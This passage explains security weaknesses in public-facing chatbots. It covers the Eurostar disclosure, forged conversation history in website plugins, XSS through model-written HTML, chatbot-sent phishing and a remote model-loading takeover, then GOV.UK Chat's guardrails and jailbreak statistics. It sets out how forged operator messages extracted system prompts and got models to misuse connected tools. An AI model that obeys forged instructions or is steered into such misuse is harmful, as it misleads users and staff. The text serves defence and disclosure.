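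Checking sources is also harder at scale. America.gov draws on so many websites that approving a site cannot mean someone has checked its pages. A chatbot that also searches the open web, as ChatGovt does, has no author records for much of what it finds, so its operator has to rely on the filters and votes again.

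## Weak points in the web software around the chatbot

Ordinary web software passes the user's question to the language model, adds the operator's instructions and displays the answer. An attacker can exploit a fault in this software even if every document in the knowledge base is genuine, and some of these kinds of fault are much older than language models.

### The path of a message

When a user presses "send", the browser sends a server a request containing the text. The server assembles the prompt and passes it to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The model returns its answer to the server, which passes it to the browser for display.

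The user controls the browser and everything it sends to the operator's server. Free tools let anyone edit a request before it leaves the computer. The server therefore can't rely on anything the chat window does, such as limiting the length of a message or labelling it as safe.

Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains that chatbot software sends the whole conversation again with each new message because the model keeps no memory of it. If a taxpayer asks about the deadline for filing a return and then types "And if I'm late?", the model needs the first question to make sense of the second.

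Either the server or the model's supplier can store the conversation between messages. Some developers leave it in the user's browser instead, so they don't have to store anything, but the user can then rewrite it. Each message in the history is labelled by author, usually "system" for the operator, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the chatbot, and "tool" for material from another program. The instruction hierarchy gives the most weight to "system" messages. A user who can edit the history can therefore change what the chatbot seems to have said, or add an order that seems to come from the operator.

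Suppose the imaginary tax office's chatbot has correctly told a user that a late return incurs a penalty. The user edits the copy of the conversation in his browser so that the chatbot appears to have cancelled the penalty, and then asks it to confirm. A check on the new message alone finds nothing wrong, because that message is harmless. The model receives the false reply as its own and may well confirm it. The server therefore has to verify the whole history it passes to the model.

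### The Eurostar chatbot

Ross Donald, who heads a testing team at the British security company Pen Test Partners, found this fault in the chatbot on Eurostar's website. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the discovery began when a researcher was planning a train journey from London.

Cybersecitalia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber* reports that when Donald asked the chatbot how it was, it refused with exactly the same words it used for other forbidden questions. He inferred that a separate guardrail, not the model, was blocking the questions.

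*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's account of the flaw. The browser sent the entire conversation to the server with each new message. A message that passed the guardrail received a cryptographic signature, a code the server could use to confirm the approval. But the server checked the signature only on the newest message. Donald could make the newest message harmless and put his real request into an earlier one, which went to the model unchecked.

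He used this to get the model to reveal its name and its system prompt. The name is less reliable, since a model can get its own name wrong.

The system prompt required the model to write its answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that it could link to help articles. The chat window displayed whatever HTML the model returned. Donald got the model to return HTML he chose, and used only harmless examples. An attacker could have used the same fault to show a fake payment link or run a program in the browser.

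The last fault was that the server accepted simple values such as "1" or "hello" as identifiers for conversations and messages, which were meant to be UUIDs, long codes that are normally random. Donald argued that an attacker might be able to plant HTML in one conversation and have it appear in another person's chat, but he did not try this.

Getting Eurostar to respond took much longer than finding the faults. Donald reported them on 11 June 2025 through the company's published procedure for reporting security problems. He wrote again on 18 June and got no reply. On 7 July his colleague Ken Munro contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. About a week later Eurostar told him to use the reporting procedure, and on 31 July the testers learned that Eurostar had no record of their report, according to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*. Eurostar had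 meanwhile handed the procedure to an outside company and opened a new reporting page. Donald asked how many other reports had been lost in the change.

The accusation of blackmail came during the LinkedIn exchange. According to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, Munro had asked only for confirmation that the reports had arrived, and the head of security answered that some people would see this as blackmail. That was less direct than most of the headlines suggested, but still an odd reply to such a request. Donald pointed out that nobody had made a threat.

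Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025, just over six months after the first report.

Accounts of the repairs differ. Willing writes that the testers confirmed the fixes before publishing, while SiliconANGLE reports that Eurostar dealt with some of the issues but it is unclear which ones. Donald himself wrote that he did not know how Eurostar had fixed them or whether it had fully fixed them all. The testers may have found that their attacks no longer worked but not learned what had changed on the server.

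### How serious the Eurostar faults were

Eurostar told City AM, for the article *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk and that a customer login protected all data. It also said it had promptly addressed any issues from early testing. The claim of promptness is hard to reconcile with the seven weeks between Donald's first email and the discovery that Eurostar had no record of it, unless the company meant other tests.

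A developer who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models, went further in Eurostar's defence. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo argues that a vulnerability generally means somebody crossed a security boundary and caused demonstrable harm, such as reading another customer's messages or changing a booking. By that standard, most of what Donald found was expected behaviour or a weakness worth fixing.

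| Fault | What Donald showed | What he did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail checked only the newest message | Edited earlier messages reached the model | An unauthorised action or access to private data |
| Disclosure of instructions | The system prompt and a model name | That either was useful for a further attack |
| Unsafe display of HTML | HTML of his choice appeared in his own window | HTML appearing in anyone else's window |
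| Unverified identifiers | The server accepted made-up values | Access to another person's conversation |

mldangelo is on firm ground about the system prompt. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts for some of their own chatbots, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Eurostar's contained a password. The argument about the guardrail is less convincing. The developer says that getting past it merely lets a user steer the model with different text, as users of language models always can. But Eurostar had put the guardrail there to prevent exactly that, and it did not work. The likely cost was free use of the model and some embarrassing screenshots, which is minor but not nothing.

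The developer accepts that displaying HTML was a bug. As demonstrated, it was "self-XSS", meaning that users could attack only themselves. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find security faults, does not normally accept such reports unless the fault affects other accounts.

The identifiers are the hardest to judge. A standard random UUID has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. An attacker trying a million values a second would need more than 10¹⁷ years on average to find one of a million open conversations. But the server accepted made-up values, so he might not have needed to guess. He could have started a conversation under an identifier he had chosen and tried to get a victim's browser to open it.

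This would have worked only if the server stored conversations and sent them back to any browser that supplied the right identifier, which nobody has shown. Eurostar's browser already sent the full history with each message, so the server didn't need to look up an old conversation to answer. Donald could perhaps have found out by using two browsers of his own, without opening any customer's chat.

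Eurostar's claim about customer accounts therefore fits the evidence, while City AM's headline goes beyond the evidence. But the claim is incomplete, because a login does not protect a name or booking number that a customer types into the chat. An attacker could also get a customer's card details without access to customer records, by showing them a convincing false link and letting them enter the details themselves.

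Donald himself did not consider the faults extremely serious. He was more worried about what would happen if Eurostar connected the same chatbot to personal data. Both sides have some commercial interest, since Pen Test Partners sells security tests and Promptfoo makes a tool for running them.

### Forged history in website plugins

Other operators had the same fault as Eurostar. Many smaller organisations add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made piece of software that connects the site to a language model. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues searched the July 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for the code that 20 such plugins leave in a page. They found it on 3,094 websites, as they report in *Wild Chatbots*, a research poster from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

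| Fault | Plugins | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Did not verify the chat history | 8 | More than 1,500 |
| Exposed system prompts | 3 | More than 500 |
| Exposed administrators' documents word for word | 3 | More than 250, at universities |

Users could see the system prompts in the requests that their own browsers sent, without having to trick the model. The documents may have contained email addresses and other information that the universities did not mean to publish.

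The full study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), used a larger sample. It examined 17 plugins, found on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The team installed each plugin on a test website and watched the traffic between browser and server. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history sent by the browser without verifying it. Seven of these let a user add messages labelled as the operator's, and the eighth let a user add only false chatbot replies. Four plugins exposed the system prompt in plain text.

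When the researchers visited 200 of the 8,000 websites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. If the same proportion held across all 8,000, about 5,000 would have a working chatbot. The researchers also left out products for large organisations, such as Zendesk's, which they consider generally less prone to these faults. The full list of affected sites still included local governments, universities and international airports, not only small shops.

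The team tested how much forged conversation history helps an attack by trying to obtain the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Just asking for the prompt worked 1 per cent of the time. Adding a forged message from the operator raised the success rate to 56 per cent, and adding a forged reply from the chatbot raised it to 55 per cent. At least one method worked on 219 of the chatbots.

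The researchers could not compare these prompts with the originals. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions, so the models may have made up some of the prompts. Most were probably genuine, because 76 per cent were close variations on the plugin's own templates or other available ones. For the same reason, most revealed little worth hiding.

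In a laboratory test of 11 models, researchers built a chatbot for a water-bottle shop and told it to do nothing outside its role. They then tried to make it reveal its prompt, write computer code, and send a web address of the attacker's choice to a company's internal message channel. The table gives the success rate for each kind of message, with ten attempts per model.

| Attacker's aim | False operator message (%) | False chatbot reply (%) | Ordinary user message (%) |
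|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| Write computer code | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Send the address to staff | 40 | 67 | 38 |

The figures for false operator messages aren't directly comparable with the other two columns because they come only from OpenAI's five models. The other companies' models did not accept extra messages of that kind. Still, the first two rows show how much depended on the web software. Attackers who could write only as users failed, while those who could forge the chatbot's replies succeeded more than a third of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may resist these attacks better.

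Sending the address to staff often worked without any forgery. A system prompt telling the model to stick to its role did little to stop it from misusing a connected program.

None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the operator's control panel, although in some cases the operator could find them in the model supplier's logs. A customer could use a forged conversation to get a chatbot to confirm a refund, then demand the money, citing the Air Canada decision. The company's control panel would show a real confirmation from its chatbot but not the forged messages that led to it.

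The server can also undermine a model's training by mislabelling text, even when the user forges nothing. Seven of the 17 plugins put passages from the website into the prompt under the operator's label. In another of Kaya and colleagues' tests, an instruction planted in a customer review succeeded 35 per cent of the time when the software added the review to the system prompt, and 6 per cent when it used the "tool" label. Operators can therefore reduce the risk from planted text by changing how it is labelled.

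The team reported the forged-history fault to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server. The developer of the second most popular added only a warning in the logs, saying that some customers' systems relied on being able to change messages. The other six had not fixed the fault when the paper appeared, though one of them had promptly fixed a separate fault that exposed system prompts. In April 2025 the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 5,700 websites.

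### Answers that run as code

A browser builds a page from HTML, which can include programs called scripts. If a website displays an outsider's text without first making it harmless, any script in that text runs as if it were part of the website. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. A chatbot gives outsiders a new way to attempt it, because they can ask the model to write the HTML.

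In August 2025 researchers reported such a fault in Lena, the customer service chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, lists the possible results as stolen session cookies, malicious code and perhaps access to company systems. Lenovo has since fixed the fault. Willing mentions a similar fault, also fixed, in a chatbot from Yellow.ai.

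A session cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in the browser after a user logs in. The browser sends it back with every request so the user does not have to enter a password each time. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account until the session ends.

A script can also reach the staff who take over conversations from a chatbot. An attacker could get the chatbot to include a script in its answer, which the software stores with the conversation, and then ask for a human. When a support agent opens the conversation on an internal page, the script runs in the agent's browser if the page displays the stored answer as HTML. The script can send the agent's session cookie to the attacker, who may then be able to read other customers' conversations.

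This attack works only if the internal page runs the script, scripts can read the cookie, and the staff system accepts the stolen cookie from an outside computer. But the agent does not have to click anything, and may see only a slightly odd message. mldangelo names this route as one that would have made Eurostar's HTML bug a real vulnerability.

A chatbot without a language model may have the same problem, because a user can type HTML into the question. If IRS employees who take over from the chatbot can see the taxpayer's earlier messages, their page must also treat those messages as plain text. There is no evidence that it fails to do so.

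### Emails, keys and servers

Some chatbots can email users a copy of the conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security faults, discovered that some of these chatbots did not properly check who was asking. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that his request seemed to come from a real customer. He then typed an instruction into the chat that got the chatbot to send what amounted to a phishing email, a message designed to trick the recipient, from the company's own address. De Ceukelaire earned more than 50,000 dollars in rewards for his tests of customer service chatbots.

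A tax office should be particularly careful with this feature, because people learn to check the sender before they trust an email about their taxes, and this email would really come from the tax office.

Other faults expose data that should stay on the server. One plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study connected the browser directly to OpenAI, which revealed the operator's key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. Anyone who copied it could use the model at the operator's expense without going through the chatbot. After two warnings, the developer had only partly fixed this. The most popular plugin sent the browser the raw results from connected programs before the model turned them into an answer. If a result contained a customer's full record, a user could read all of it even if the chatbot mentioned only a delivery date.

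The most complete takeover came through the software that runs the model. Deutsche Telekom's *The chatbot as exploit* describes a fault that the company's testers found in early 2025 in Rasa, a product for building chatbots. Rasa stored parts of its model in files that could also contain commands, and it ran those commands when it loaded the files. It also had an interface for replacing the model remotely. The testers used this interface to load their own model and took full control of the server.

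An intruder with that much control could change every answer and read every conversation, regardless of the guardrails. The intruder would first have to reach the interface, which an operator can close to outsiders. Rasa fixed the fault, and the testers confirmed the fix.

### Repairs

None of the repairs requires a better language model.

| Fault | Repair that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Eurostar and eight plugins trusted a history from the browser | Keep the history on the server, or verify all of it |
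| Eurostar's and Lenovo's pages displayed the model's HTML | Treat the model's output as plain text on every page |
| Eurostar's server accepted made-up identifiers | Create identifiers on the server and tie each to a session |
| Plugins sent keys, prompts or documents to the browser | Keep them on the server |
| Chatbots emailed transcripts without a proper identity check | Send them only to an address that the user has verified |
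| Rasa ran commands from a replaced model | Restrict access to the interface and use files that cannot carry commands |

Keeping the history on the server is the simplest answer to forgery, because the browser then sends only the new message. If the history has to stay in the browser, Kaya and colleagues suggest that the server sign each genuine message with a secret key. Separate signatures are not quite enough, because a user could still delete messages, change their order or copy them from another conversation. The server can prevent this by including the previous signature in each new one:

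s_n = MAC_K(c, n, r_n, m_n, s_(n−1))

MAC is a standard function that turns its input and a secret key K into a short code. Here c is the conversation's identifier, n is the message's position, r_n is its label, m_n is its text and s_(n−1) is the signature of the message before it. If a user changes the second of ten messages, its signature no longer matches. The user cannot calculate a new one without the key, so the server rejects the whole history.

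The user can still cut off the end of a signed conversation and continue from an earlier point, because the remaining messages are genuine. This may let him repeat a request until he gets the answer he wants. Verification also doesn't stop him from spreading a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless. The guardrail has to check the whole conversation to catch that.

The usual fix for unsafe HTML is escaping. Before displaying text, the software replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that the browser shows as an ordinary character. A script then appears as text instead of running. Escaping would have protected Lenovo's users and, if the staff pages had also used it, its support agents. It would also have made the button that EduBot wrote for SentinelOne's testers harmless on any page that displayed it.

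Eurostar wanted HTML because its chatbot had to link to help articles. The model could instead have picked an article from a fixed list, and ordinary software could have built the link. Escaping does not stop the model from writing a false web address as plain text, so the software should also check any address before turning it into a link.

Tying an identifier to a session means the server records which browser or account started a conversation and opens it only for that one. An attacker who guesses or invents an identifier then cannot open the conversation. An attacker with a stolen session cookie still could, because the server would treat him as the owner. Websites can mark a cookie so that scripts cannot read it, which would prevent the theft in the Lenovo case, but a script already running could still act on the page in the user's name.

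The remaining repair is to give the chatbot only the power its job requires. Stricter instructions help only partly. When Kaya and colleagues told their models to ignore any request to change how the models used connected programs, the attacks' success rates fell by 40 to 75 per cent. Limits enforced by ordinary software give firmer protection. If the program that notifies staff can post only fixed messages to one channel, the model cannot use it to send staff a false link, even if a user persuades it to try.

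Access checks on bookings and tax records also belong in ordinary software. The server should not accept a reference number typed into the chat as proof that someone may access a record. A newer Eurostar service lets people search for trains inside ChatGPT, but they still have to book and pay on Eurostar's own website, according to Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead as it becomes first rail operator*.

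## How a government service guards and tests its chatbot

Chatbot operators add guardrails, which are separate checks on the user's question or the drafted answer. These are needed because even well-built web software cannot stop a user from typing a forbidden request or a language model from misreading a genuine page. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot in the British government's mobile app. The chatbot is a good example because GDS has published much of its design and some of its test results.

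### One question's path through GOV.UK Chat

According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the service from October 2025, ordinary software first searches each question for patterns that suggest personal data, such as an @ sign in the middle of a word or a run of 16 digits. If it finds an email address, a phone number or a card number, it rejects the question and tells the user. It will probably miss a name or an account of somebody's illness, because these have no fixed pattern.

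The server saves the accepted question in its own database and works from that copy. This should make a conversation harder to forge than it was at Eurostar, where the server relied on the browser's copy of earlier messages.

A language model then checks the question in two ways. One is the input guardrail. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, part of the code documentation, the model checks for jailbreak attempts, including attempts to expose the chatbot's prompts, and returns "pass" or "fail".

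The chatbot also has a classification step, which GDS calls question routing and explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The model works out what the user wants and picks a response from a fixed set. It answers "Hi, how are you?" with a greeting, for example, and handles a request for personal advice differently from a request for information. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.

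The UTR question passes, so the retriever compares its embedding with those of about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages. The site has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS leaves out types of document likely to contain personal data. It splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings with the text, which helps keep each rule in context.

The software ranks documents by type as well as similarity. GDS reviewed all the document types on GOV.UK and gave them different weights to move current and relevant material up the list. Current guidance should therefore rank above an old announcement with almost the same wording.

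Claude, Anthropic's language model, receives the selected passages with labels for their headings and page descriptions. Its instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, cite what it uses and ignore what it learned in training. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, Claude gives a partial answer.

Before the user sees the draft, the output guardrail uses another call to a language model to check it against a numbered list of rules. The rules cover personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things. DSIT also lists unsuitable language and tone. The model returns the numbers of any rules the draft has broken, and the software translates these into names so that staff can see what went wrong. If the draft passes, the user receives it with links to the pages it draws on.

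| Check | What it looks for | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data patterns | Phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers | The software rejects the question and tells the user |
| Input guardrail | Jailbreaks and attempts to expose the prompts | The software blocks the question |
| Question routing | Greetings, requests for advice, harmful or irrelevant questions | The model gives a different kind of response |
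| Output guardrail | Personal data, illegal advice, political rhetoric, unsuitable tone | The software withholds the answer |

An attacker has to get one message past several of these checks, which probably don't fail independently. In the version that DSIT described, the same Claude model classified questions, wrote answers and checked them, so a disguise that got past it once might do so again. If the input guardrail, the answering model's own training and the output guardrail each missed one attack in 20, only one attack in 8,000 would succeed if their failures were independent, but more would succeed if the same attacks tended to get past all three. Encoded text apparently got past every check in the EduBot test.

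The output rules that GDS names concern unsuitable content. A polite answer with the wrong filing deadline breaks none of them.

### From a small experiment to a public app

GDS began in July 2023 with a prototype that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (January 2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included a red team of officials from across government who tried to break the system. A dozen users then tested the chatbot, and GDS invited 1,000 more to a private pilot.

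Nearly 70 per cent of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. But the answers were less accurate than GDS wanted, and the model sometimes made things up, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, wrote under the post that the model had been "quite robust" against deliberate attempts to break it, though the red team had found some weaknesses and GDS had added safeguards against them.

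Later tests were less reassuring. *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that by July 2024 red teams had exposed problems that GDS did not believe it could solve by rewriting the prompts, so GDS added a check on the finished answer. It chose a single model call that covered all the rules over a separate call for each, which would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. The long combined prompt made mistakes more likely, but the results in testing were good.

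In that first version, when an answer broke a rule, the user saw a general message that did not name the rule. GDS was particularly concerned about false positives, where the guardrail blocks a harmless answer. Because the pilot was closed to the public, GDS accepted that some bad answers would get through. Its published results from the later pilots give no false-positive rate.

In November 2024, just before a larger pilot, GDS wrote about jailbreaks in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024). It admitted that its own testers had used them to produce harmful output and that users might do so too, but said that people who asked ordinary questions were very unlikely to see any. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, and the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), helped with the safeguards.

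British government services are supposed to publish their source code, and in January 2025 GDS agreed to publish most of the chatbot's code but not its prompts. According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GDS's jailbreak tests had shown that reading the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contained inflammatory examples of how the chatbot should not behave, which could have embarrassed GDS.

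A guardrail's prompt is probably more useful to an attacker than an ordinary system prompt, because it describes what the guardrail checks for. Keeping it private is sensible, but prevents outside researchers from examining the rules.

The table shows how many people used the service at each stage.

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
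| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First weeks in the public app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

The pilot figures come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and those for the public app from *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which GDS published at the official launch on 14 May. For the first seven weeks, GDS had offered the chatbot in the app without advertising it, so that staff could watch how people used it. The app had 563,000 registered users by the launch, as Trendall reported, and they had to opt in to use the chatbot.

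Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in its latest. Experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers covered only part of the question. GDS does not say whether the two scores came from the same set of questions. Over the same period it changed the language model, the retrieval and the question handling, so the scores can't show how much any one change helped.

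Users' opinions changed much less. In the later survey of 45 people, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, almost the same as in the first experiment. A survey that small could easily have missed a real improvement.

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, which GDS attributes mainly to newer models that are more powerful but slower. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. One solution is to display the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. But the output guardrail checks a complete draft, so a user might read a forbidden sentence before the check had finished. GDS says it would therefore have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

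GDS has published little about performance since the launch. In *GOV.UK app*, Cummings (2026), a GDS director, mentions thousands of users in July. In August GDS described the app's screens in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) and still called the chatbot experimental. Neither post gives new figures for accuracy or jailbreaks.

### What the 508 attempts show

GDS reported in March 2026 that the chatbot's guardrails had stopped all 508 attempts to jailbreak it during the two pilots. If each attempt was a single question, about one question in 52 was an attack. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, made the same claim about the October 2025 pilot in a written answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

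The meaning of the claim depends on how GDS identified the attempts, which it does not explain. The simplest way would have been to count the questions that the input guardrail flagged. But if GDS counted only those questions, a perfect score would be almost inevitable, because the software blocks every question the guardrail flags.

Suppose the pilots had really contained 600 attempts. The guardrail blocked 508, the answering model refused another 80 that the guardrail had missed, and 12 succeeded unnoticed. The operator would still report 508 attempts and no successes, although 2 per cent of the attempts had worked.

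GDS did have other ways to notice a success. The output guardrail examined the drafts, automated monitoring flagged suspicious conversations for staff, and people read some of the logs. In the website pilot, staff reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers out of 23,838. If ten successful jailbreaks had been spread at random through that pilot, the chance that this sample contained at least one of them would have been:

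1 − (1 − 1,084/23,838)^10 ≈ 0.37

The reviewers would probably have seen none. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's subject, so the sample would have left out most requests for rude poems or hidden instructions.

The count would leave some uncertainty even if GDS had found every attempt. With no successes in 508 independent tries, the highest success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the solution of:

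(1 − p)^508 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.6 per cent, or one success in 170 attempts. At that rate, somebody who made 508 attempts of the same kind would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent or equally skilful, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of what we can conclude from 508 failures.

The larger problem is that the count doesn't show how many of the 508 attempts came from skilled, determined attackers. GDS recruited the website users for a study and gave the app users access through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps. Most of these users presumably wanted an answer about tax or benefits, and those who tried a jailbreak may have given up after a refusal or two. A determined attacker could study the published code, practise on a Claude model elsewhere, and send hundreds of variations from several accounts.

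Red teams partly make up for this because they try harder than most users to break the chatbot. DSIT reports that AISI and the testers who ran a separate security test of the whole system found the chatbot resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee it would resist every jailbreak. GDS brought AISI back for checks before the release. The published accounts don't give the red teams' number of attempts or success rate, so their tests can't be compared with the pilots.

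Anthropic also gave advice and engineering support, according to DSIT's record, and Baroness Lloyd said that Anthropic and AISI had both helped with the guardrails and red-team tests. The testers are well qualified, but none of them is fully independent. Anthropic supplies the model, and AISI belongs to the same department as GDS. An outside team with permission to publish its methods and failures would provide stronger evidence.

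A successful jailbreak of the current service would probably do little more than embarrass the government, because the chatbot reads only public guidance and cannot act for the user. The 508 attempts provide no evidence of how the chatbot would handle planted documents, since the input guardrail checks only the question.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

Ordinary mistakes are likely to affect far more people than jailbreaks. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure of 90 per cent applies only to those answers, then out of 100 suitable questions, 79 get an accurate answer, about 9 get an incomplete or wrong one, and 12 get none. GDS reported the same performance after the soft launch, so up to 1,300 of the first 15,000 questions may have received an incomplete or wrong answer. No successful jailbreaks are known.

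Some misleading answers would be hard for any reviewer to classify. The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot whether a person starts to pay tax on earnings of £12,570 a year, the tax-free amount. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* explains that the chatbot correctly said no, but that tax begins with the next penny. Somebody who wanted to know when deductions would appear on their payslip might easily misunderstand the answer.

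Language models without GOV.UK Chat's retrieval and checks also make mistakes about public services. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, sent more than 22,000 prompts to several models and compared the replies with official sources. The prompts imitated people's questions about health, taxes and benefits, and were not meant to deceive the models. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but quality varied widely and was worse on specialised or unusual questions.

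Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model wrongly stated that a parent needed a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have led people to go to court unnecessarily. An OpenAI model wrongly told a person caring for an orphaned child that Guardian's Allowance was only for the guardians of a child who had died.

The ODI also found that the models rarely replied that they did not know. They tried to answer every question, often at such length that the important facts were hard to find. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12 in every 100 questions unanswered, which is annoying, but some of those non-answers may have prevented a confident mistake.

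The ODI did not test GOV.UK Chat, so its results don't measure how well that service performs. Some of the models it tested were small or already old, and current ones may do better. But the study shows how badly models can go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them, so an operator who sees a false answer about Guardian's Allowance can't assume an attack caused it.

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 with ordinary questions, and it told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which was illegal. It also wrongly suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes these tests and what the city did next.

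Checks for jailbreaks and offensive language would not have caught any of this, because the questions were legitimate and the replies were polite. An output rule against illegal advice might not have helped either. The checking model can detect that an employer's share of the tips is illegal only if it has learned New York's law or compares the answer with a page that states it.

Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot but kept it online. New York University's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a professor there, calling this "reckless and irresponsible". The city corrected some answers, added warnings not to treat them as legal advice and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Warnings are a weak remedy for a service meant to explain the law to people who don't know it.

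The chatbot still had problems in December 2025, when the city's auditor found that it gave inconsistent responses and could not answer basic questions about city services, according to a summary by the NYC Comptroller (2025). The full NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* criticises the management of the wider MyCity project, on which the city had spent more than 100 million dollars. The chatbot was a small part of that project, and its foundations reportedly cost nearly 600,000 dollars.

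In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down. On the chatbot's page, the city announced the end of the test and sent visitors to its main website. The city had taken roughly two years to withdraw the chatbot, although anyone could reproduce its errors by typing a plain question.

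To tell a mistake from manipulation, someone investigating a wrong answer needs a log of the whole conversation and the passages that the retriever selected, not just a screenshot. If the question is ordinary and the passages are correct, the model probably made a mistake. If a passage is false, staff have to find out who wrote it and whether they did so on purpose. A strange instruction earlier in the conversation suggests that the user steered the answer. MyCity's errors were easy to classify because reporters published their questions and readers then tested the chatbot themselves.

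### When a guardrail fails

GOV.UK Chat's logs should contain most of what such an investigation needs. The service keeps each question, the answer and the individual model responses for 12 months. Members of the AI team can read them through an internal website, which also highlights malicious use. The system records who looks at what. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) describes a GDS plan to export the data to separate storage in case somebody held the government liable for an answer.

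The logs are a risk because people tell a government chatbot about their health, debts and families. The pattern check removes only some personal data, so an intruder who read the logs might still recognise individuals.

Live monitoring is meant to catch what the guardrails miss. Software flags possible safety and quality problems in real conversations to staff. During the soft launch, the chatbot received about 300 questions a day, few enough for staff to read a good share. If each of the app's 563,000 registered users asked one question a month, it would receive nearly 19,000 a day, and staff could read only the flagged ones and a small sample of the rest.

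If the same kind of model runs the guardrails and the monitoring, both may miss the same attack. GDS could estimate how much it was missing by regularly reading a random sample of answers, chosen without the software's help and including answers that had passed every check. This would also make a future count of jailbreak attempts more convincing.

Once staff confirm a failure, somebody has to decide what to switch off. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, GDS handles the chatbot like its other applications, although some instructions about whom to contact are in a non-public document. GDS built the chatbot with familiar tools partly so that its existing on-call engineers could support it at night. These engineers will know how to deal with a crashed server, but they may not know whether a strange answer is harmless or an attack that affects everyone, so they need clear authority to turn the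 chatbot off before a specialist arrives.

The right repair depends on which part failed. If a GOV.UK page is false, its publisher can restore the old text, and the publishing system sends the change to the chatbot's index almost immediately. The same connection would deliver an attacker's false page just as quickly. GDS chose this connection because the alternative could be days out of date, a serious fault in a service that explains changing rules.

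If a new prompt or guardrail causes a problem, staff can return to an earlier version. GDS keeps the prompts in a private package, separate from the public code, so it has to make sure that the versions of each are compatible. A new language model can also cause problems. The version of the chatbot that DSIT recorded in 2025 specified an exact, dated release of Claude, which prevents an unannounced change of model and gives staff a known version to return to.

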